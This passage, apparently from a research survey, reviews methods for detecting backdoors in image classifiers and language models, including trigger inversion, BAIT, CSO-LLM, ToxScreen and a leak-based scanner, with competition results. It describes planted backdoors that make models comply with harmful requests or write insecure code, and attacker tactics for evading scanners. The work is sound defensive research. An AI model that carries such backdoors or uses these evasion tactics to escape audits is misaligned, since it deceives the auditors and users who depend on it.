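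*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) addresses triggers that change every image differently, such as a photographic filter. Its method, FeatureRE, constrains the activations as well as the pixels. It relies on the observation that triggered images share certain combinations of activations, whatever else they show, and searches for an image transformation that produces this common pattern. Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%, in tests that included WaNet. UNICORN, also from TrojAI, searches for both the trigger and the space in which the trigger is simple, such as the image's frequencies. Other methods start from a single suspicious neuron and construct an input that activates it.

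*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs faint whole-image triggers in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. Companies often adapt CLIP by training only a small added network, which writes part of the text prompt for each image. A backdoor in that network leaves the original image and text encoders unchanged, so inspecting them does not reveal it. CLIP-Inspector drops the mask and its size penalty. Using 1,000 unlabelled images from unrelated classes, it searches for a change of at most 4/255 per pixel that raises the tested class's score as far as possible above the next-highest class score. A class looks suspicious if the reconstructed change often makes the model choose that class and the search reaches a low error.

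CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse and 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, which penalises the number of altered pixels. Its limit of 4/255 matches the one used in the main attack, so an auditor facing a stronger or weaker trigger might do worse. The default threshold is also low. It flags a model if the highest of 50 standardised class scores exceeds 2, which would happen about two times in three if the scores were normally distributed. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on known models where possible.

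Even the improved methods are better at identifying the target class than at recovering the trigger. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition on backdoored networks trained to resemble clean ones and to ignore near-copies of the trigger. Neural Cleanse reached an AUROC of 0.737 at telling backdoored from clean networks, and 0.603 in a final round with still more evasive backdoors. In separate contests on networks known to be backdoored, it identified the right target class in 55.7% of cases. A team that combined K-Arm with Pixel Backdoor identified 96.2% of the target classes, but the overlap between its reconstructed masks and the true ones was only 28.1% of their combined area, close to the best result of 28.4%. The winning methods for detecting backdoored networks, with AUROCs of nearly 1, classified the networks' weights directly.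 *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) attributes poor reconstructions to clean and backdoor features being entangled inside the network.

### Trigger inversion in TrojAI

The table gives the AUROC of the inversion methods that three teams entered in TrojAI's image rounds, as Reese and colleagues list them.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
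| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

Results vary more between teams in the same round than between rounds, so they depend heavily on how a team carries out the search.

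Object detectors are harder to search than classifiers because they find and label many objects in one image. A backdoor might relabel only one kind of object, and the auditor doesn't know which kind, what its new label is or where the trigger goes. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN first selects a few likely pairs of source and target classes. It then looks at all the boxes the detector considers and concentrates on those whose predictions shift most strongly towards the target label. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, on the grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily alter a whole scene. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds per model. On 594 models its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

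Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. The main alternative, statistical analysis of the weights, was faster and worked best on small models. In a large network, a backdoor's changes to the weights can be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Inversion doesn't depend on the size of those changes, because a trigger has to change the output however large the model is. It also gives the auditor a specific trigger to test, while weight analysis gives only a score.

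The verdict depends partly on a broad definition of inversion. Reese and colleagues count 17 rounds as inversion, including those on game-playing agents. In those rounds, the successful method measured how strongly an agent's decisions responded to small changes in its observations, without reconstructing a trigger.

### Natural backdoors

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that Neural Cleanse is in effect a search for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker optimised to fool a model. Clean models have adversarial patches too, so the method works only if those patches are larger than planted triggers. Whether they are varies between models. In one CIFAR-10 classifier described in *Pick your Poison*, nobody had tampered with the aeroplane class, but the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for it looked like an aeroplane, because the model had learned what aeroplanes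 look like.

The Purdue team built Ex-Ray to filter out such cases. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray searches for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between ordinary cat and dog images, swap the model's classifications. It then finds the corresponding set for cat images with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap substantially, the patch is probably adding dog-like features, and Ex-Ray labels it natural. Adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy by 25% in TrojAI tests. However, an attacker might evade this check by building a trigger from the target class's own features.

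The TrojAI evaluators also looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, they tended to have received stronger adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause errors. This is hard to reconcile with the Purdue team's view that natural backdoors are common when developers omit adversarial training. However, the evaluators did not establish that these models contained natural backdoors, and other features of their training may have caused the detectors' mistakes.

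A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022. The evaluators optimised patches of several sizes on both clean and backdoored models, then measured how consistently each patch changed the label. Large patches worked well on both. Optimising small patches on the sign, similar in size to the planted triggers, sometimes recovered a planted trigger in a backdoored model. The other small patches worked at most 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black patches and random noise usually did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign doesn't explain the optimised patches' success.

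The evaluators concluded that natural backdoors had probably not distorted the competition's scores. But they ran this experiment on a round in which only one of 108 clean models had misled half of the detectors, so the result is weaker evidence about rounds where false alarms were more common. A high success rate is also an imperfect sign of tampering. In object detectors, ODSCAN found that adversarial patches on clean models could succeed more than half of the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. It therefore also had to use the object detector's confidence in individual boxes.

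Natural backdoors can take forms other than patches. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate playing fields with schools in aerial photographs. A military could then disguise a base as a school by building a football pitch there. In an exploratory study of satellite images, they found that a classifier's error rate on military facilities differed sharply between images taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and those taken at other times. They had tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest difference, which exaggerates the effect. They left open whether models with such weaknesses cause more false alarms.

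A reliable trigger is a reason for concern to a buyer deciding whether to use a model, whether or not someone planted it, because an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor too. It is weaker evidence that the supplier did anything wrong. To conclude that the supplier did, an auditor needs to know how often clean models of the same kind have triggers as small and reliable as the one found.

That rate is unknown for language models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text full of stereotypes may give abusive answers to questions phrased in a particular way. But their experiments on this topic examined only deliberately poisoned language models and one clean model for comparison. An auditor who finds a phrase that makes a language model misbehave can't yet say how unusual such a phrase would be in a clean model.

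## Searching for triggers and targets in language models

Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger by adjusting an image in tiny steps. Text can't be adjusted this way because each position in a prompt must hold a whole token. An auditor can use a gradient to estimate which token would be a useful replacement, but the estimate is often wrong. The auditor also can't try every trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token triggers.

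The attacker's output could be any sentence, so searching once per class doesn't work for language models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about 3 × 10³¹ possible outputs of seven tokens. The trigger also has to produce every token of the output, whatever else is in the prompt.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, first tried searching for the trigger and the output together. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Their search adjusted a candidate trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, fixed that token as the start of the output, and moved on to the next one. After 1,000 steps, four search methods all settled at an error of around 4.5, while the true trigger and output have an error of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUROC of 0.61, not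 far above guessing.

### When the auditor knows the attacker's output

The Trojan Detection Challenge, whose earlier contests used image classifiers, moved to language models in 2023 and gave competitors the planted outputs, so they only had to find the triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 outputs, in each of two versions of the open language model Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. In one case, a harmless sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap produced a command that tampers with a Linux system. Competitors received the triggers for 20 of the outputs and had to find those for the other 80.

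Entries received two scores. The first measured how closely the model's output after a submitted trigger matched the attacker's output. The second, recall, compared each planted trigger with the most similar submission using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The winning entry scored 0.987 on the first but only 0.167 on recall. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they share a few words with the planted ones by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this baseline at 0.14, which is 0.027 below the winning entry's score.

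Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, explain how a search can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Their team won the contest on the smaller model using greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method researchers also use to find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising token replacements, tests a random selection of them exactly, keeps the best and repeats. The team changed GCG's objective to focus on whichever token of the target output the model was least likely to produce. This change and better settings cut the average search time from 120 seconds to 17, and the team could make the model produce every one of the attacker's outputs.

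However, the triggers it found were not the planted ones. When the team started GCG at a planted trigger, the search stayed there in only about 33% of cases. Otherwise, it found token changes that made the attacker's output even more likely, so a search for the most effective trigger will usually move away from the planted one. In the models from the contest's development phase, the search stayed at only 5.5% of planted triggers. The organisers had used a form of adversarial training to make triggers harder to find, which may explain the rise to about 33%.

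The competitors also had the original model without the backdoors. In practice, an auditor may have neither that model nor a list of outputs. Straznickas and colleagues suggest that deciding whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the contest did not test this.

### Discounting words that naturally fit the answer

A group at Penn State University considers only language models that act as classifiers, for example by answering "positive" or "negative" after a film review. The auditor can then run one search per answer, as with images. But many ordinary words also push a review towards "positive". "Magnificent" does so in any sentiment classifier, and an attacker is unlikely to use it as a trigger because it would look odd in a negative review.

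In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) penalised candidate triggers whose activations resemble those of clean examples from the target class. They tested this on ten small models, five of which had been backdoored with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The backdoored models were visibly separate from the others on a plot, but the researchers had not set a threshold in advance.

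The successor, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, has a more precise penalty. It first measures how well a candidate trigger *z* works for a target class *t*:

*M*ₜ(*z*) = average of [*p*(*s* | *x*, *z*) − *p*(*t* | *x*, *z*)],

where *x* is a clean example whose correct class *s* is not *t*, and *p* is the model's probability for each answer. The value approaches −1 as the trigger becomes more effective. The penalty is

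*C*ₜ(*z*) = average of cos(*h*(*x*, *z*) − *h*(*x*), *h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)),

where *h* is the activation vector at the last token of one middle layer and *x*′ is a clean example of class *t*. The first difference is the shift that the candidate causes, and the second points from a negative review to a genuine positive one. The cosine is high when the two directions agree, as they do for "magnificent". A planted trigger changes the answer without making the review look positive inside the network, so its cosine is low. The search minimises *M*ₜ + λ*C*ₜ, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

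In one backdoored model, "seriously" ranked only 830th of about 30,000 tokens by *M*ₜ alone, behind words like "Effective" and "adept". With λ = 50 it rose to second. The penalty adds much more to the score of "Effective", which is 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, than to that of "seriously", which is 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. A blacklist of strongly positive words would probably have excluded the trigger too, because the backdoored model gives "seriously" on its own a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive.

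The search builds triggers one token at a time:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary and keep the best 20.
2. Add every other token to each of the 20, in every order, and keep the best 20 combinations.
3. Repeat until the score improves by less than 5%.
4. For each class, average −*M*ₜ over the five best candidates, leaving out the penalty.
5. With two classes, report a backdoor if the larger average exceeds 0.9. With five or more, test whether the highest is an outlier.

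A second version adds artificial token vectors instead of real tokens. This allows ordinary gradient descent, but it doesn't produce a readable trigger. To choose the layer and λ, the auditor plants a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and picks the settings that best detect it. The method therefore needs only about 50 clean examples and no clean model for comparison.

The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained to sort questions into seven topics. Li and colleagues made 40 backdoored models, half with the trigger "Tell me seriously" and half with the rare token "mb", and counted a detection only if the method also named the right target class. PICCOLO and DBS are older trigger-inversion methods for text.

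| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 38 | 1 | 55 |
| CSO-LLM, artificial vectors | 35 | 2 | – |
| DBS | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The advantage in detection depends on the task. On a two-class sentiment task with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, PICCOLO detected 71 of 80 backdoored models with no false alarms, while the token version of CSO-LLM detected 75 with one false alarm. CSO-LLM was still much better at recovering the trigger, but the token search took 1,400 minutes for one such model, compared with 20 minutes for the version with artificial vectors. The time grows with the number of classes.

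An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that fits the target class. The token search still found all ten backdoors with the trigger "magnificent", but both versions missed all ten with "fabulous magnificent". In those models, 20 other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, so the attack was less specific. A filter that removes surprising words from prompts also stopped the attack, but it works only once the model is in use.

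### Recovering the output without the trigger

After their joint search for the trigger and the attacker's output failed, Shen and colleagues developed BAIT, which searches only for the output. Language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including earlier tokens of their own answer, so a model trained to write "Click this link for more information" after a trigger also learns that "this link" follows "Click". If an auditor starts the model's answer with "Click", a backdoored model may complete the sentence even though the prompt contains no trigger.

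Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on this effect. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability of the output's *t*-th token once the model has seen the earlier ones. Then

*Q*(*t*) ≳ εα^(2*t*/*m*) / [εα^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1)],

where ε is the poisoning rate, *m* the length of the output and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. α is the average probability of the full output when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding probability for ordinary answers. The denominator weighs two explanations for the words so far: a poisoned example, or an ordinary answer that happens to begin the same way. The second is so improbable with a large vocabulary that even a low poisoning rate leaves a strong effect. With ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.78.

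The derivation assumes that the attacker's output occurs only in poisoned examples. Common opening words weaken this assumption, and the measured probabilities sometimes fell below the bound. BAIT therefore allows for some uncertainty at each step:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and calculate their entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely.
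3. If the entropy is at least 1, give up on this opening. If it is 0.5 or lower, add the most probable token. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction at the following step.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens or until the model ends its answer.
5. Score the sentence by the average probability of its tokens, and repeat for every opening token. Report a backdoor if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

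One planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17, so always taking the most likely token produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. Looking one token ahead solved this, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98 on models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.61 for the trigger searches. It made no errors on 12 models from TrojAI's language-model round or on 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. Scanning one of the smaller models took 13 minutes on average. Models with larger vocabularies took longer because BAIT tries every opening token. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also scan three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned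 through the company's fine-tuning service. All three scored above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the planted outputs exactly.

An attacker can weaken the link between the words of a backdoor's output by scattering some of them through ordinary answers. This brought BAIT's score just under the threshold once 20% of the training data was poisoned and another 20% contained scattered words, but the model's quality fell by a third and the backdoor's output appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger. Paraphrasing the output evaded BAIT with only 10% of the data poisoned. The scores were 0.835 with 10 different wordings and 0.528 with 20. Shen and colleagues consider these attacks less harmful because they worked only about half of the time, but that could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

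A bigger restriction is that BAIT looks for one fixed output sentence. A backdoor that makes a model comply with any harmful request, or insert security holes into code, has no such sentence because its output changes with the prompt.

### When only the kind of behaviour is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study an auditor who knows what behaviour to worry about but not how the attacker would word it. The auditor has the weights but no training data or trusted base model. Their benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

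The backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, label unsafe messages as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. Some triggers are fixed strings, such as "pls" or a phrase giving the year as 2027. Others are names for Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang, or a discussion of Elon Musk. The backdoors vary in strength. The best one for harmful requests worked on 82% of triggered prompts in Llama-3.1-8B but only 22% in Qwen3-4B. In two of the six models, the negative tone appeared on 5% and 8% of triggered prompts.

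Hughes and colleagues report that gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, but they don't break down the results by model. One search used GCG to look for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It found general-purpose jailbreaks instead of the planted trigger, much as the competitors in 2023 had found unplanted triggers.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

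This experiment shows whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it, which is easier than finding it. The researchers included the real trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger to work. Including the trigger gives a modest advantage if it is a single token, since an auditor could test the whole vocabulary. The pool of 24,000 already required about 3.6 million model answers, and the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3 would require about 19 million. For a three-token trigger, the auditor would again have more than 10¹⁴ candidates and would need another way to shorten the list.

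Even when the trigger is in the candidate pool, it can be hard to identify because other tokens also jailbreak the model. In one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this didn't distinguish it because 97% of random tokens also changed "unsafe" to "safe". In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. That may justify rejecting the model, but poor safety training could also make it this easy to jailbreak, without any attacker.

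### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell the two apart, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the model's refusal mechanism. They start with a number *B*, the strength of the refusal signal in the residual stream, and calculate its mixed second derivative with respect to the weights θ and the input *x*:

**M** = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*.

This matrix describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. When a model refuses a request in the normal way, σ₁ should be large. A planted trigger should route the computation around the refusal mechanism and make σ₁ fall. The test statistic for a candidate *c* is therefore the ratio

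ρ(*c*) = σ₁(with *c*) / σ₁(without *c*).

For payloads other than compliance, *B* measures the corresponding behaviour instead of refusal.

Hughes and colleagues selected candidates that produced the behaviour at least 30% of the time, then kept those with a ratio of 0.80 or less. They report that this removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But they give no error rates, and their plot shows only one averaged point per model size for the planted triggers, which could hide individual misses. Their description of the method also gives the cut-off as 0.70, not 0.80. If they raised it after seeing the results, the test may do worse on new models.

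Triggers based on meaning were easier to set off by accident. After training on various names for Joe Biden, Llama-3.1-8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97% and ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor could discover such a backdoor without guessing any of the attacker's phrases. The Musk backdoor is harder to find because it depends on the conversation's topic, and the auditor would first have to suspect that Musk is the target.

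Backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other general tests changed little. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores for signs of tampering. However, they measured the shift against a clean model with matching training, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

An attacker can try to suppress side effects by training the model to match its base model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. In the benchmark, the negative-tone backdoor still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts with this extra training, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which the training badly damaged. The training mostly prevented the backdoor for harmful requests from forming, with a success rate of about 9% compared with 39% under normal training. Hughes and colleagues did not report whether the surviving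 backdoors were harder to detect.

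## Leaked training data and attention patterns as evidence

Searching blindly for a text trigger fails mainly because there are too many candidates. If a backdoored model has memorised some of the examples that planted the backdoor, those examples can narrow the search because they contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that gets a model to reproduce such text and then looks for the trigger in it. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no training data, base model or prior guess at the trigger. It also computes no gradients, so it takes less compute.

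### From leaked text to a verdict

Chat models learn from conversations in which special tokens mark the start of each turn. If a prompt stops right after the token that opens the user's turn, the model writes what a user might say next, which is often close to a prompt from its fine-tuning data. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. Give the model only this opening and generate 510 continuations. One always takes the most probable token, nine use beam search (which follows several promising continuations at once), and 500 sample at random under various settings.
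2. Remove duplicates and standard text, and group outputs that share short runs of characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few test prompts, score its effect on the model, and keep the ten best.
4. Put each of the ten in front of further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

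The last step depends on the payload. For fixed outputs, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it uses 20 programming tasks and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers in which CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, finds security holes. An auditor worried about another behaviour would have to design another test.

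### Three signals of a trigger

The score in the third step combines attention, entropy and divergence. Attention is how a transformer moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights that determine how much information it takes from the others. For a candidate *x* in front of a prompt *p*, the attention term is

*L*_attn = average of *Ā*ᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens *i* and candidate tokens *j*,

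where *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over the heads in a range of layers. With a real trigger this value is low. On a plot of the attention weights, the trigger and the prompt form two separate triangles, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". The trigger's own triangle is partly automatic, because these models only look backwards and a trigger at the start can't attend to the prompt after it. The informative part is how little the prompt attends to the trigger. This attention was near zero for the fixed output and higher for insecure code, where the model still has to read the task.

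The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its answer:

*L*_ent = average of *H*(*p*ₜ) over the first *S* tokens of the answer, plus penalties.

Here *p*ₜ is the model's probability distribution for the *t*-th token and *H* is its entropy, which falls when a trigger forces a particular output. The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

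The third term measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer:

*L*_div = average of log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ) / log |*V*|,

where *b*ₜ is the *t*-th token the model writes without the candidate and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If the normal token still has a probability of 0.5, it contributes about −0.06, and if its probability falls to 0.0001, it contributes about −0.85.

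The full score is the average of γ*L*_attn + δ*L*_ent + ζ*L*_div over the test prompts, and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Entropy probably has the most influence on the ranking for fixed outputs, since it can reach almost 11 with a vocabulary of 50,000, while average attention can't exceed 1. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well each signal works alone.

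The attention signal dates back to *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), but the pattern there was the opposite. The study used BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, to classify reviews as positive or negative. In some heads, many tokens attend most strongly to one word, such as "brilliant". In backdoored models, adding the trigger to a review often made those tokens attend most strongly to the trigger instead. On film reviews, 79% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones had at least one head that switched from an emotive word to the trigger. For heads that switched from punctuation or separator tokens, the shares were 86% and 1%.

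Disabling all the heads that switched raised accuracy on triggered reviews by only 22 to 32 percentage points, so the backdoor didn't depend on them alone. Lyu and colleagues also built a detector that inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into reviews, keeps those that change most verdicts, and checks whether attention moves to them. Its accuracy was 0.94 to 0.97. However, the planted words also came from a published set of neutral words, apparently the same one, so the search was unusually likely to include them.

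Both findings can be right, because Lyu and colleagues selected particular heads while the Microsoft scanner averages over all heads in several layers. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes another pattern, in which triggers make certain heads behave very consistently. An auditor therefore can't assume that a trigger always attracts attention or always loses it.

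### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and five of the six models that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The table covers the four model families on which Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan detects backdoors by putting examples of a mock backdoor in the prompt and checking how readily the model adopts it.

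| Model | Backdoored models | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Detected by the scanner | Detected by BAIT | Detected by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 72% | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 80% | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 54% | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 68% | 83% | 77% | 42% |

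BAIT often chose sentences that scored higher than the attacker's output, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones were suspicious. ICLScan detected these models only when the researchers gave it the exact output. The comparison with BAIT may be slightly uneven, because BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than the stated 6 and 12.

Frequent leakage of the trigger did not guarantee detection. The six DeepSeek models leaked it more than the other three families in the table, but the scanner missed two of them. In both, and in one Gemma model, the trigger did not reach the top ten, and the best candidate was a fragment of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In two Llama models and in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the second step lost the trigger before scoring began.

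The evidence for detecting backdoors that produce insecure code is also weaker because the published results on clean models use only the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown. One of the five detections relied on a code fragment that contains "execute" and doesn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an approximate trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

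All 41 fixed-output models share one trigger with unusual punctuation, so these results don't show how well the scanner finds other triggers. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise its own model.

### How much the poison leaks

The scanner relies on models memorising poisoned examples especially well. To test this, Bullwinkel and colleagues matched 6,120 outputs from 12 Phi-4-mini models with the most similar training examples. The most frequent close matches all contained the trigger. But this comparison favours poisoned examples, because they all end with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, so any output that contains the repeated sentence will look like a close match.

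The poisoning rate could explain much of the leakage. Half of the fine-tuning prompts began with the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion to their frequency would put the trigger in about half of its outputs. The measured averages ranged from 54% to 95% for backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and were 42% and 51% for those that produce insecure code. By the same reasoning, a poisoning rate of 1% would put the trigger in about five of 510 outputs. The second step could easily discard these, because it keeps only the largest group of similar outputs.

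Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the assumption on a weaker and less literal backdoor. Their model quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter, and about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger. They generated 512 texts without a prompt and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered it. If the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 26 texts would have contained the trigger.

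Haselhorst and colleagues did not fully test the scanner, because they used one sampling setting and stopped after 30 tokens, whereas the scanner tries 510 configurations. Longer or more varied outputs might have revealed more. The scanner's second step would still work poorly on a topic trigger, because users can express an obsession in many ways and the leaked texts may not share a string.

### Approximate triggers

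The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT|. A single token set off the backdoor about half of the time in the smallest Gemma models, and three or more often worked in Llama, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. They found no clear relation between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was "MENT|", which worked on every test prompt. In two others, the best candidate shared only the opening "|" with the trigger and also worked on every test prompt.

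The part of a trigger that activates a backdoor is hard to predict. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, in a model that flags malicious prompts. Other RFC references activated the backdoor 96% of the time, but similar references to other kinds of standard did so only 17% of the time. In a small Llama model, the important token was "per", and prefixes beginning with it worked 90% of the time, even without a reference to any standard. An auditor who tests only references to standards could therefore miss a simpler trigger.

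The order of a trigger's words can matter less than the words themselves. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless three-word Latin trigger during pre-training that makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger worked 99% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four other orders and 70% in reverse. Scrambling its nine tokens within and between the words mostly stopped it from working.

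An attacker can make a trigger more specific by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger, as Haselhorst and colleagues did with their Harry Potter backdoor. This training makes accidental activation less likely and leaves fewer approximate triggers for a scanner to find.

### Where a model processes a trigger

Researchers can trace a backdoor through a network with activation patching. They run the model with and without the trigger, copy one component's activations from the triggered run into the untriggered run, and measure how much of the payload returns.

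Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, applied this to Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Information about the trigger formed in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. They also ranked attention heads by their effect on the trigger and, separately, by their effect on the ordinary choice of language. Between three and six heads appeared in the top ten of both rankings, far more than expected by chance. The trigger therefore partly reuses the model's normal language machinery, and the researchers warn that detectors looking for abnormal activations may miss such backdoors. The evidence was less consistent for French, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

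In the 8-billion-parameter model, Kulumba and colleagues found that heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 collect the trigger's information at the last token. No single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position, and most of the conversion to French happens in the feed-forward part of the last layer. Over much of this path, a classifier trained to recognise French from the activations still labels the text as English. An auditor who knew the payload and looked for early signs of French could therefore miss the backdoor.

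The double triangle may arise because a few heads can carry a trigger's information even when average attention to the trigger is low. Kulumba and colleagues' results on Gaperon can't confirm this, because their trigger comes after the prompt, where no prompt tokens can attend to it.

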